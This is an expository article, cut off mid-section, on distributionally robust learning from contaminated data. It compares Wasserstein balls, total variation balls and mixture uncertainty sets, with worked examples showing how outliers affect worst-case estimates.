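# Robust Learning from Contaminated Data: Wasserstein Balls, Mixture Sets and the Cost of Robustness

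## Contaminated data, Wasserstein distance and worst-case learning

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods from statistics, optimization and machine learning for choosing a model when the available data do not quite follow the distribution the model will be used on. Ordinary learning treats the data as a fair sample and picks the model with the smallest average loss on them. A distributionally robust learner instead defines a set of plausible distributions and picks the model whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest.

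The results of worst-case learning depend almost entirely on the chosen set of distributions, and the right set depends on what is wrong with the data. A thermometer that reads a fraction of a degree high makes every reading slightly wrong, while one that occasionally sends an error code of 999 makes a few readings useless. These faults need different mathematics, and one data set can easily have both.

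### Expected loss and a handful of bad points

Let $\xi$ stand for a data point, $\theta$ for the parameters of a model, and $\ell(\theta,\xi)$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on that point. If the true distribution is $P$, the learner would like to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta,\xi)].$$

Nobody knows $P$, so the learner uses the observations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ in its place and minimizes the average loss on them:

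$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,\xi_i).$$

Empirical risk minimization replaces $P$ with the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts weight $1/n$ on each observed point. If the points are many independent draws from $P$, this replacement does little harm.

The weakness is that each point has a small fixed weight but its loss is unbounded. Under squared loss, $(\theta-\xi)^2$, the minimizer is the sample mean. If 99 points average zero and one more is at 10,000, the mean is 100. Moving that one point to a million raises the mean to 10,000. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the sample that someone must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that the sample mean's breakdown point is $1/n$, so corrupting a single point is enough.

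Suppose the true data equal −1 or +1 with probability one half each, so their mean is 0. We want to estimate this mean from observed data in which 95% of the points come from the true distribution and 5% equal 100. With unlimited observed data, the ordinary mean is $0.95\times 0+0.05\times 100=5$, well outside the range of the true data. Under the true distribution, an estimate $\theta$ has expected squared loss $1+\theta^2$, which is 1 at the correct estimate of 0 and 26 at the estimate of 5. The difference of 25, which more data of the same kind would not reduce, is the excess risk, defined as the expected loss of the chosen model minus that of the best available model, both under the true distribution.

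The median of the observed data is +1. This is also wrong, but its excess risk is only 1, and the median would still be +1 if the bad points were at a million. So the damage comes from the bad points and the squared loss together.

### A few points replaced by anything

The oldest formal model of gross errors is Huber contamination. The observed data come from

$$P_{\text{obs}}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H,$$

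where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination fraction and $H$ is a distribution about which the learner assumes nothing. In the example $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $H$ puts all its mass at 100.

The matching way to measure distance between distributions is total variation, the largest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any event $B$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{B}\,|P(B)-Q(B)|.$$

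Equivalently, the total variation distance is the share of probability mass that one must move to turn $P$ into $Q$, regardless of how far it moves. In the example, the event "the value is 100" has probability 0 under the true distribution and 0.05 under the observed one. No event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.05.

Huber contamination at level $\varepsilon$ always keeps the observed distribution within total variation $\varepsilon$ of the truth, but not every distribution within that distance can arise from Huber contamination. Huber's adversary can only add bad mass to a scaled-down copy of the true distribution, whereas an adversary with a total variation budget can also choose which good mass to remove. For example, suppose the true distribution puts half its mass at −1 and half at +1, and an adversary moves 5% of the total mass from −1 to +1. The observed data then split 45%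 to 55%, and the total variation distance is 0.05. Huber's formula with $\varepsilon=0.05$ does not allow this, because it would leave at least 47.5% of the data at −1.

In a stronger version, the adversary sees the clean sample first and then replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of its points. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call this the strong contamination model, and it is the standard assumption in recent algorithmic work. This adversary is more powerful because it can delete the good points whose removal does the most harm.

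### Every point moved a little

Total variation distance is a poor measure of the error from a thermometer that reads slightly high. If the true values are −1 and +1 and the thermometer adds 0.1 to each, it records −0.9 and 1.1. The true and recorded distributions have no values in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, its maximum, even though each value moved by only 0.1.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how far the mass moves. Picture one distribution as a pile of sand and the other as the shape the pile should have. A transport plan $\pi$ lays down how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan, where moving a unit of mass over distance $r$ costs $r^p$, followed by a $p$-th root:

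$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\,\|X-Y\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all joint distributions of $X$ and $Y$ in which $X$ has distribution $P$ and $Y$ has distribution $Q$. What follows mainly uses $W_1$ and $W_2$. Total variation is also a minimum transport cost, where every move costs 1 regardless of distance, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) prove in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

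For the uniform shift of 0.1, both $W_1$ and $W_2$ equal 0.1. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, call this kind of corruption local, meaning that all the points may move but their average displacement stays below a radius $\rho$. They call corruption global when an $\varepsilon$ share of the points is replaced arbitrarily.

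Now apply the same formula to the outliers at 100. The true distribution has half its mass at −1 and half at +1; the observed one has 0.475 at each and 0.05 at 100. To restore the truth, send half of the bad mass to −1, a distance of 101, and half to +1, a distance of 99:

$$W_1 = 0.025\times 101+0.025\times 99=5.00.$$

This plan is no longer optimal for $W_2$, because squaring the distances gives the longest moves disproportionate weight. A better plan sends all the bad mass to +1 and restores the balance by moving 0.025 of good mass from +1 to −1. The mass-weighted sum of squared distances is $0.05\times 99^2+0.025\times 2^2=490.15$, and its square root gives $W_2\approx 22.1$.

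Put the bad 5% at a general location $M$ to the right of +1 and the first calculation gives $W_1=0.05M$. The distance grows in exact proportion to how far out the outliers lie, while total variation does not notice:

| Corruption of the true data | Total variation | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Observed mean | Excess risk of that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of points at 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
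| 5% of points at 100 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 22.1 | 5 | 25 |
| 5% of points at 1,000 | 0.05 | 50.00 | 223.4 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Every point moved by +0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A duality theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein helps explain why the columns for $W_1$ and the observed mean agree. By this theorem, $W_1(P,Q)$ equals the largest gap between $\mathbb{E}_P[f]$ and $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$ over all functions $f$ whose slope never exceeds 1. The mean is the expectation of $f(x)=x$, so it can never move by more than $W_1$, and in the example it moves by exactly that much. Total variation has a similar description, but with functions that take values between 0 and 1. A small total variation distance therefore guarantees that the expectation of any bounded quantity barely changes, but it does not limit the change for an unbounded quantity such as a squared error.

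Some work uses both measures for different purposes. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026), for example, quantifies the contamination of a sample in total variation but evaluates the repaired distribution in $W_1$, partly because $W_1$ is so sensitive to where the outliers lie.

### Worst-case learning

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single expectation in the learning problem by the worst expectation over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions:

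$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)].$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set; many papers call it an ambiguity set. One can read the formula as a game in which the learner first commits to a $\theta$ and an adversary, who has seen it, then picks whichever distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ makes that $\theta$ look worst. The most common choice is a ball around a nominal distribution, usually the empirical one:

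$$\mathcal{U}=\{Q: W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho\}.$$

At $\rho=0$ the ball contains only $\hat P_n$ and the problem is empirical risk minimization again. A larger $\rho$ gives the adversary more room.

The order $p$ has to suit the loss. Suppose the loss is squared error and the ball uses $W_1$ with radius $\rho$. The adversary can move a mass of $\rho/M$ a distance $M$ and stay within the ball however large $M$ is. This adds roughly $(\rho/M)\times M^2=\rho M$ to the expected loss, which is therefore unbounded. Li and colleagues note more generally that any loss with faster than linear growth has an infinite worst case over every $W_1$ ball of positive radius. With $W_2$, the adversary can move only a mass of $\rho^2/M^2$ that far, which adds about $\rho^2$, so the worst case stays finite.

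The example also shows that protection in the sense of DRO need not include protection from outliers. For estimating a mean under squared loss with a $W_2$ ball, the adversary's best move is to push every data point directly away from $\theta$, in proportion to its existing distance. The worst-case loss then has a closed form:

$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[(\theta-\xi)^2]}+\rho\Big)^2.$$

For every $\rho$, this expression is minimized at the same point as the ordinary average squared error. In the running example, that point is 5. Enlarging the radius past 22.1 brings the true distribution inside the ball, but the learner still answers 5. A set that contains the true distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the true mean. Mean estimation is a special case, since for many regression and classification losses the radius does change the model, through a penalty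 on large coefficients.

### Four distributions, three gaps

Much confusion about robustness goes away once the distributions involved have separate names. Li and colleagues arrange them in a chain:

$$P\;\xrightarrow{\text{contamination}}\;P_{\text{train}}\;\xrightarrow{\text{sampling}}\;\hat P_n\;\xrightarrow{\text{shift}}\;P_{\text{test}}.$$

$P$ is the true distribution, from which clean data would come. $P_{\text{train}}$ is the contaminated distribution that actually produces the training data. $\hat P_n$ is the finite sample in the learner's hands, and $P_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution that the model meets in deployment. (If the adversary tampers with a sample already drawn, sampling comes before contamination, but the sources of error are the same.)

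In the running example, $P$ is the fair split between −1 and +1, and $P_{\text{train}}$ has 5% of its mass at 100. A sample of 100 points will contain five bad ones on average, with a standard deviation of a little over two, so the sample mean could easily be 3 or 7 rather than 5. Without contamination, it would seldom be more than 0.2 from zero. The distribution might also change at deployment, for example by the uniform shift of 0.1.

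Robust statistics deals with the gap between $P$ and $P_{\text{train}}$, using estimators such as the median and procedures that discard suspicious points. DRO deals with the drift from $P$ to $P_{\text{test}}$ and with the error that comes from having only finitely many observations. Blanchet and colleagues base this division on timing, since contamination happens before the learner decides and shift happens afterwards. Whether one uncertainty set can serve for both is disputed.

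Contamination causes problems for a method designed for the other two gaps. Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a ball around $\hat P_n$ contains $P_{\text{test}}$ if its radius is at least the sum of the three gaps. With 10,000 observations in the running example, sampling contributes about 0.2 to that sum in $W_1$, drift contributes 0.1 and contamination contributes 5, so outliers account for almost the whole radius. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) identifies the same problem in real data sets, where transporting outliers back to the normal data adds so much to the Wasserstein distance that a standard ball needs a large radius to contain the true distribution.

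Switching to a set that only allows reweighting the observed points does not help. As Blanchet and colleagues explain, the adversary then raises the weight of the points with above-average loss and lowers the weight of the rest. This can help when the high-loss points belong to a minority group that the model serves badly. But when they are recording errors at 100, the learner gives them more weight than plain averaging would.

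### Two histories

The two halves of the subject developed separately. In statistics, George Box introduced the word "robustness" in 1953 for procedures that are not sensitive to small departures from ideal assumptions, and John Tukey showed around 1960 that some standard procedures perform badly under such departures. In 1964 Peter Huber formalized the problem with the mixture model above, taking the true distribution to be normal. He proposed a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits a distant point's influence on the estimate. Hampel (1992), in his *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's article the founding paper of the stability theory of statistical procedures. David Donoho and Richard Liu followed with total variation neighbourhoods in 1988.

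Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO in optimization to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For decades, most uncertainty sets contained every distribution with given moments. But very different distributions can share their first few moments, so such sets always include implausible ones, even when there is ample data to rule them out. In the 2010s, researchers therefore turned to neighbourhoods of the empirical distribution, which shrink to that single distribution as the radius goes to zero.

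Georg Pflug and David Wozabal built a transport-based set in 2007 for choosing investment portfolios with finitely many possible outcomes. The approach spread after 2018, when Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn, and separately Chaoyue Zhao and Yongpei Guan, showed that many such problems with continuous data reduce to convex programs of finite size. In the same year, Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi applied Wasserstein sets to adversarial training, in which a machine learning model trains on examples deliberately perturbed to mislead it.

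Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for decisions that hold up when some data points are outliers. In most papers with the phrase in their titles, it now means protection against a shift in the distribution after the data are collected. The methods in these papers can be quite fragile when outliers are present.

### Which distributions should the set contain?

Several natural sets contain the true distribution of the running example, but they differ widely in their other members. The smallest $W_1$ ball around the observed data that contains the true distribution has radius 5. This ball also contains the observed data with every point moved 5 to the right, and the means of its members range from 0 to 10. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 also contains the true distribution, but some of its members keep all the existing outliers and put another 5% of the mass at a million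 or any larger value, so their means are unbounded. A third set consists of every distribution obtained by deleting 5% of the observed mass and rescaling the rest. It contains the true distribution too, and the means of its members range only from 0 to about 5.3.

Mixing the observed distribution with 5% of any other distribution gives a set that does not contain the true distribution, because mixing only dilutes the outliers from 5% to 4.75%. This does not matter if the learner trusts the training data and expects the bad points to appear in deployment, as in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026). But if the loss is unbounded and the bad component is arbitrary, the worst case is infinite for every model, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. The bad component must therefore be restricted, and *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity*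 (2026) confines it to a Wasserstein ball.

Each of these sets is a guess about what went wrong with the data or what will go wrong later. The set must be large enough to include the distribution that matters, but making it too large forces the learner to guard against distributions that will never occur. Researchers disagree about which distributions the set should contain.

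## The case for a single Wasserstein ball around the data

A decision tuned to one sample tends to perform worse on a second sample from the same distribution, even when neither contains outliers. The argument for using a single Wasserstein ball, with no separate allowance for outliers, starts from this problem. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) therefore want a set of distributions rich enough to contain the true one with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the learner too cautious. The set should also be easy to build from data and lead to a problem that standard software can solve.

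### Reaching outcomes that nobody has observed

The main alternative to the Wasserstein ball was a ball in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to the same outcome. Every distribution in a KL ball around the observed data must put positive mass on each observed point. A continuous distribution gives every single point probability zero, so, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, a KL ball of any radius excludes it. A Wasserstein ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions.

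KL divergence also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate this with a photograph, summarized by its histogram of grey levels from 0 to 255. The camera has lost some contrast, making the black pixels lighter and the white ones darker. The KL divergence between the true histogram and the observed one is 5.05, but between the histogram of a picture too dark to make out and the observed one it is only 2.33. Any KL ball around the observed histogram that is large enough to include the true image therefore includes the dark one. $W_1$ gives the sensible order, with the true image at a distance of 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0.

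The same defect matters when the nominal distribution is a convenient approximation. An insurer might model its reserves over time as Brownian motion, a continuous random path, because this makes the probability of ruin easy to compute. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, note that the likelihood ratio between Brownian motion and a process with piecewise straight paths is not well defined, so a KL ball cannot cover the error in the approximation. A transport distance between the two processes can still be small.

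If the ball contains the true distribution $P$, the chosen model's expected loss under $P$ is at most the largest expected loss over the ball, which the learner has already computed. The learner therefore gets both a model and an upper bound on its expected loss on new data. For independent draws from a light-tailed $P$, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius at which the ball contains $P$ with any chosen probability, such as 95%. This radius shrinks as the sample grows. Small measurement errors require only a slightly larger radius.

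### How the adversary spends the budget

The worst case is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, but duality turns it into a problem with one extra variable.

Each of the $n$ data points carries mass $1/n$. A distribution in the ball, together with its transport plan, amounts to a list of destinations for each point's mass. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution of destinations for the mass at $\xi_i$. The adversary then solves

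$$\sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(\theta,\xi)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\|\xi-\xi_i\|^p\le\rho^p.$$

Now put a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on each unit of transport cost, and credit the adversary with the price of the whole budget. The adversary's total becomes

$$\lambda\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[\ell(\theta,\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\xi_i\|^p\big].$$

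For any plan within the budget, this total is at least the loss the plan achieves, because the credit covers what the plan pays. The price also means that the points no longer compete for a shared budget, so the adversary can treat each one separately. And since an average over destinations cannot beat the best destination, sending all of a point's mass to one place is good enough. Choosing the price that gives the lowest total yields

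$$\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{\xi}\big[\ell(\theta,\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\xi_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

These steps prove only that the left side is at most the right. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove equality for $W_1$ when the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions. Gao and Kleywegt prove it for every order $p$, and Blanchet and Murthy prove it for much more general transport costs.

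The formula also describes the adversary, who moves each data point to wherever the loss, minus a penalty for moving there, is largest. If the optimal multiplier on that penalty is positive, the adversary uses the entire radius of the ball. If it is zero, the radius is large enough to move all the mass to the point of highest loss. Gao and Kleywegt add that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, one exists with at most $n+1$ points. In that distribution, every data point moves to a single new location except perhaps one, whose mass splits between two.

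Suppose the insurer's loss is 1 if claims exceed a threshold $a$ and 0 otherwise. Moving a case over the threshold raises its loss by 1, so with $p=1$ the adversary does this only if the distance is below $1/\lambda$. The adversary moves the nearest cases first and stops when the average distance moved, taken over all cases, reaches the ball's radius. Blanchet and Murthy show that, under a mild continuity condition, the worst-case probability of exceeding $a$ is the nominal probability of exceeding $a-1/\lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal $\lambda$, so the ball acts as a safety margin of $1/\lambda^*$ on the threshold.

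For many losses the dual is also easy to solve. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn it into a convex program of finite size. This program is linear if the loss is piecewise linear and distance is measured by the sum or the maximum of the coordinate changes. Earlier methods relied on global optimization, with no guarantee of finding the optimum.

Neural networks are harder, because the loss can have many peaks as a function of the data. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero. They therefore use smooth activations and fix the penalty weight $\lambda$ instead of the radius. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared distance and $\lambda$ is large enough, the loss minus the penalty has a single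 peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Training then alternates between perturbing an example to increase this penalized loss and updating the model on the perturbed example, which takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. A large $\lambda$ corresponds to a small ball, so the method is efficient only for what Sinha and colleagues call small to moderate robustness.

### The ball as a penalty on the weights

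For linear models the dual has a closed form. Let the model predict the label $y$ as $w\cdot x$, and let the adversary move the features $x$ but not the labels. Let $\|\cdot\|_r$ be the norm that measures movement and $\|\cdot\|_s$ its dual norm, with $1/r+1/s=1$. Moving $x$ by $\delta$ changes the prediction by at most $\|w\|_s\|\delta\|_r$.

Take $W_1$ and a convex loss whose slope, as a function of the prediction, is at most $\zeta$ (the smallest such number is its Lipschitz constant). A move then gains at most $\zeta\|w\|_s$ per unit of distance. Above that price no move pays, and below it the adversary can profit without limit by sending a point off to infinity in the steepest direction. So the best price is exactly $\zeta\|w\|_s$, every point's net gain is zero, and

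$$\sup_{W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(w;x_i,y_i)+\rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|_s.$$

Li and colleagues list absolute error, the hinge loss of support vector machines and the logistic loss as cases with $\zeta=1$. If the size of the adversary's moves is measured by their largest coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the lasso.

With $W_2$ and squared loss, the adversary stretches the prediction errors just as in the case of the mean, and the result is

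$$\sup_{W_2(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[(w\cdot x-y)^2]=\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2}+\rho\,\|w\|_s\Big)^2.$$

Li and colleagues omit the outer square from this identity. The minimizing weights are the same either way, but without the square the two sides differ at $\rho=0$, where the left is a mean squared error and the right is its square root.

These formulas are probably the best practical argument for the ball. Penalties on large weights have long worked well, and Kuhn and colleagues observe that the robust interpretation helps explain why. A practitioner who uses such a penalty is in effect already guarding against the distributions in a Wasserstein ball.

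But both formulas start with the ordinary fit to the observed data, which gives outliers full weight. The radius appears only in the penalty, and nothing in either formula reduces the influence of a bad point.

### Why the estimate stays at 5

Estimating a mean is fitting a linear model with no features, where the prediction is a constant $\theta$ and the adversary moves the labels. When the adversary can move labels as well as features, the penalty in the formulas above uses the norm of the longer vector $(w,-1)$. With no features, this vector is just $-1$, which has norm 1, so the penalty is $\rho$ for every $\theta$ and does not affect which $\theta$ is chosen.

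The dual shows where the closed form for the mean comes from. Let $S(\theta)$ be the root mean squared error of $\theta$ on the observed data. With $W_2$ and squared loss, any price above 1 leads the adversary to move $\xi_i$ further from $\theta$ by $(\xi_i-\theta)/(\lambda-1)$, and the quantity to minimize over $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda\rho^2+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}S(\theta)^2.$$

The optimal dual multiplier is $1+S(\theta)/\rho$, and substituting it gives a worst-case loss of $(S(\theta)+\rho)^2$. The formulas in *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* (Malik, Kargin and Hassibi, 2026) reduce to the same expression when there is one cluster. In the running example, $S(\theta)^2=475.95+(\theta-5)^2$, so $\theta=5$ minimizes the worst-case loss for every radius.

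Under absolute loss with a $W_1$ ball, the worst case is the average absolute error plus $\rho$. The minimizer is the median of the observed data, +1, again for every radius:

| Radius $\rho$ | Estimate, squared loss and $W_2$ | Worst-case squared loss | Estimate, absolute loss and $W_1$ | Worst-case absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 476 | +1 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 719 | +1 | 10.9 |
| 22.1 | 5 | 1,932 | +1 | 28.0 |
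| 100 | 5 | 14,839 | +1 | 105.9 |

The estimate of +1 is a good one as measured by absolute error, since every value from −1 to +1 has the same expected absolute error of 1 under the true distribution. But the learner also gets +1 at $\rho=0$, where there is no ball. The protection comes from the absolute loss, under which a point at 100 affects the estimate no more than a point at 2. A larger radius only raises the worst-case expected error that the learner reports for the same estimate.

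Absolute loss also has limits in regression, because a point's pull on the slope is proportional to its $x$. When 95% of the points have $x=\pm1$, the other 5% can outweigh them all if placed at $x=20$.

### Making the ball big enough for the outliers

A defender of the ball can reply that the radius was simply too small. If the outliers lie within a known distance of the good data, the learner can compute a radius that covers them. Malik and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. Let $D$ be the $W_2$ distance between the true distribution and the distribution of the outliers. Then the ball around the contaminated data contains the true distribution with high probability at radius

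$$\rho=r_1+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(D+r_1+r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ allow for sampling error in the good and bad points and vanish as both samples grow. The square root appears because a plan can leave the good mass in place and carry an $\varepsilon$ share of the mass an average squared distance of $D^2$. In the running example $D$ is almost exactly 100, so with unlimited data the formula gives 22.4, barely above the true distance of 22.1. The assumption about $D$ is often reasonable too, since many instruments cannot report a value outside a fixed range.

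The enlarged ball therefore contains the true distribution, and the guarantee on the chosen model's loss is valid again. In the running example, with $\rho=22.1$, the learner picks 5 and obtains a bound of 1,932 on its expected squared loss, which is actually 26. The correct estimate, 0, has an expected loss of 1, but the learner rejects it because its bound is higher, at 1,982.

The worst-case distribution shows why. When the estimate is 5, the adversary moves the outliers from 100 to about 196 and the good points from +1 and −1 to about −3 and −7. The true distribution, which has no outliers, is in the ball, but its loss is far below the maximum, so it does not affect the choice of estimate. A learner who looked for the most favourable distribution in the ball would behave very differently. Kuhn and colleagues remark that this optimistic version of DRO recovers many estimators from robust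 statistics.

A short calculation shows how much coverage is worth in general. Let $\hat\theta$ be the learner's choice and $\theta^*$ the best model under $P$. If the ball contains $P$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\hat\theta,\xi)]\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\hat\theta,\xi)]\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta^*,\xi)].$$

The excess risk is therefore at most the gap between the best model's worst-case loss and its true loss. For the mean this gap is 1,981, so the bound is almost useless. For a linear model with a $W_1$ ball and a loss of slope at most $\zeta$, the gap is at most $2\rho\,\zeta\|w^*\|_s$, where $w^*$ are the best weights under $P$, because the true and worst-case distributions each lie within $\rho$ of the data. Covering outliers at a distance of about $D$ takes a $W_1$ radius of about $\varepsilon D$, so the bound is useful when the outliers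 are close to the rest of the data and grows in proportion to their distance.

Regression is a fairer test because the radius does change the model. Suppose $x$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability and $y=x$, so the true slope is 1, and let 5% of the observed points sit at $x=10$, $y=-100$. Least squares through the origin gives a slope of −8.2 and an excess risk of 85. If the adversary can move both $x$ and $y$, a $W_2$ ball of radius 1 gives a slope of −6.5 and an excess risk of 56. The smallest ball that contains the true distribution has radius 22.3, which gives a slope of −0.1 and an excess risk of 1.2.

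That is a large improvement, and it counts in favor of the ball. But it comes from shrinking the slope almost to zero, which avoids the outliers' slope by making almost no use of the relation between $x$ and $y$. A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1.

The improvement also depends on the radius growing with the outliers. If they move out to $x=M$, $y=-M^2$ while the radius stays fixed, the slope moves towards $-M$ and the excess risk grows without limit as $M$ increases. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, likewise report that the excess risk of standard Wasserstein DRO can go to infinity in simple regression problems. They regard the ball as suited to sampling error and local perturbations but not to outliers.

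The evidence from clustering is more favourable to the large ball. With several centres, the adversary's moves make the assignment of points to clusters gradual, and the centres also change. Malik and colleagues corrupted 2.5% of a sample of 500 handwritten digits, clustered the sample, and counted how many of the corrupted images were among those farthest from their cluster centres. Their method found all of them. Ordinary k-means found 46% on average, and a trimmed version, which needs to know the number of outliers in advance, found 96%. By their formula, the setting they used corresponds to a radius about 100 times the root mean square distance between the points and their blended centres. In another test, with 1,000 digits, 5% outliers, 20 clusters and a smaller radius, the trimmed version found 98% of the outliers and the robust method found 89%.

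## The case for mixing the observed distribution with a bad one

A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move every data point, but a learner may worry only about rare events. A shopkeeper, for example, may trust three years of sales records as a guide to ordinary days but not to the rare day when a promotion sharply raises demand. An uncertainty set for this case gives a large fixed weight to the observed distribution and the small remaining weight to a bad distribution. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* interprets the small weight as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. This interpretation comes from imprecise probability, a theory that represents beliefs by sets of distributions.

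A mixture set guards against bad data the model may meet in deployment, but not necessarily against outliers already in the training data. The learner still has to decide how much to restrict the bad distribution, which Huber left unrestricted.

### Adding, deleting and moving a fraction ε

Let $\hat P$ be the nominal distribution. If the adversary may add a fraction $\varepsilon$ of arbitrary mass, the set contains every $Q=(1-\varepsilon)\hat P+\varepsilon R$. The expected loss under $Q$ is the same weighted average of the expected losses under $\hat P$ and $R$. The adversary controls only $R$, and does best by putting all of it where the loss is largest:

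$$\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)]=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(\theta,\xi)]+\varepsilon\,\sup_{\xi}\ell(\theta,\xi).$$

If the adversary may instead delete a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\hat P$, then $Q$ is the remainder, rescaled to total mass 1. The adversary does the most damage by deleting the outcomes with the lowest losses. The worst case is then the average loss over the worst $1-\varepsilon$ share of outcomes. This is a conditional value at risk (CVaR), denoted $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}$, where the subscript is the share of outcomes averaged.

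A total variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ allows both changes. Any $Q$ in the ball shares at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its mass with $\hat P$. So $Q$ splits into a part of weight $1-\varepsilon$, which comes from $\hat P$ by deletion, and a part of weight $\varepsilon$, which could be anything. The average loss on the shared part is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}$, and on the other part it is at most the largest loss. The adversary reaches both limits by moving the lowest-loss $\varepsilon$ of the mass to the point of highest loss, so

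$$\sup_{\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)]=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\sup_{\xi}\ell(\theta,\xi).$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove this formula by duality when the set of possible outcomes is closed and bounded.

Take ten equally likely losses, 1 to 10, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. The ordinary average is 5.5. If 10 is also the largest possible loss, adding gives $0.9\times5.5+0.1\times10=5.95$. Deleting the loss of 1 leaves an average of 6.0. The total variation ball gives $0.9\times6.0+0.1\times10=6.4$, which is what happens when a tenth of the mass moves from a loss of 1 to a loss of 10. The results change a great deal if losses larger than any yet observed are possible:

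| What the adversary may do | Largest possible loss 10 | Largest possible loss 100 | Largest possible loss 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Add a tenth | 5.95 | 14.95 | 104.95 |
| Delete a tenth | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Both (total variation ball) | 6.4 | 15.4 | 105.4 |

Squared error on the whole real line is unbounded, so the worst case is infinite both for adding mass and for the total variation ball, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The worst case for deletion alone stays finite because the adversary can only reweight outcomes that the nominal distribution already contains.

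The simplest fix is to assume that outcomes lie in a bounded range. Another, which Kuhn and colleagues attribute to Jiang and Guan and to Shapiro, is to forbid the adversary from putting mass where the nominal distribution has none. If the nominal distribution is the empirical one, the largest observed loss then replaces the largest possible loss, and the total variation figure in the table stays at 6.4 in every column. But the shopkeeper gets no protection against a demand spike bigger than any on record.

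### Learning a region that holds most of the data

The method in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* learns a bounded region $A$, called the bulk. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bulk contains at least $1-\gamma$ of the true distribution's mass. The adversary may add bad mass anywhere inside the bulk, and a separate term in the guarantee accounts for losses outside it.

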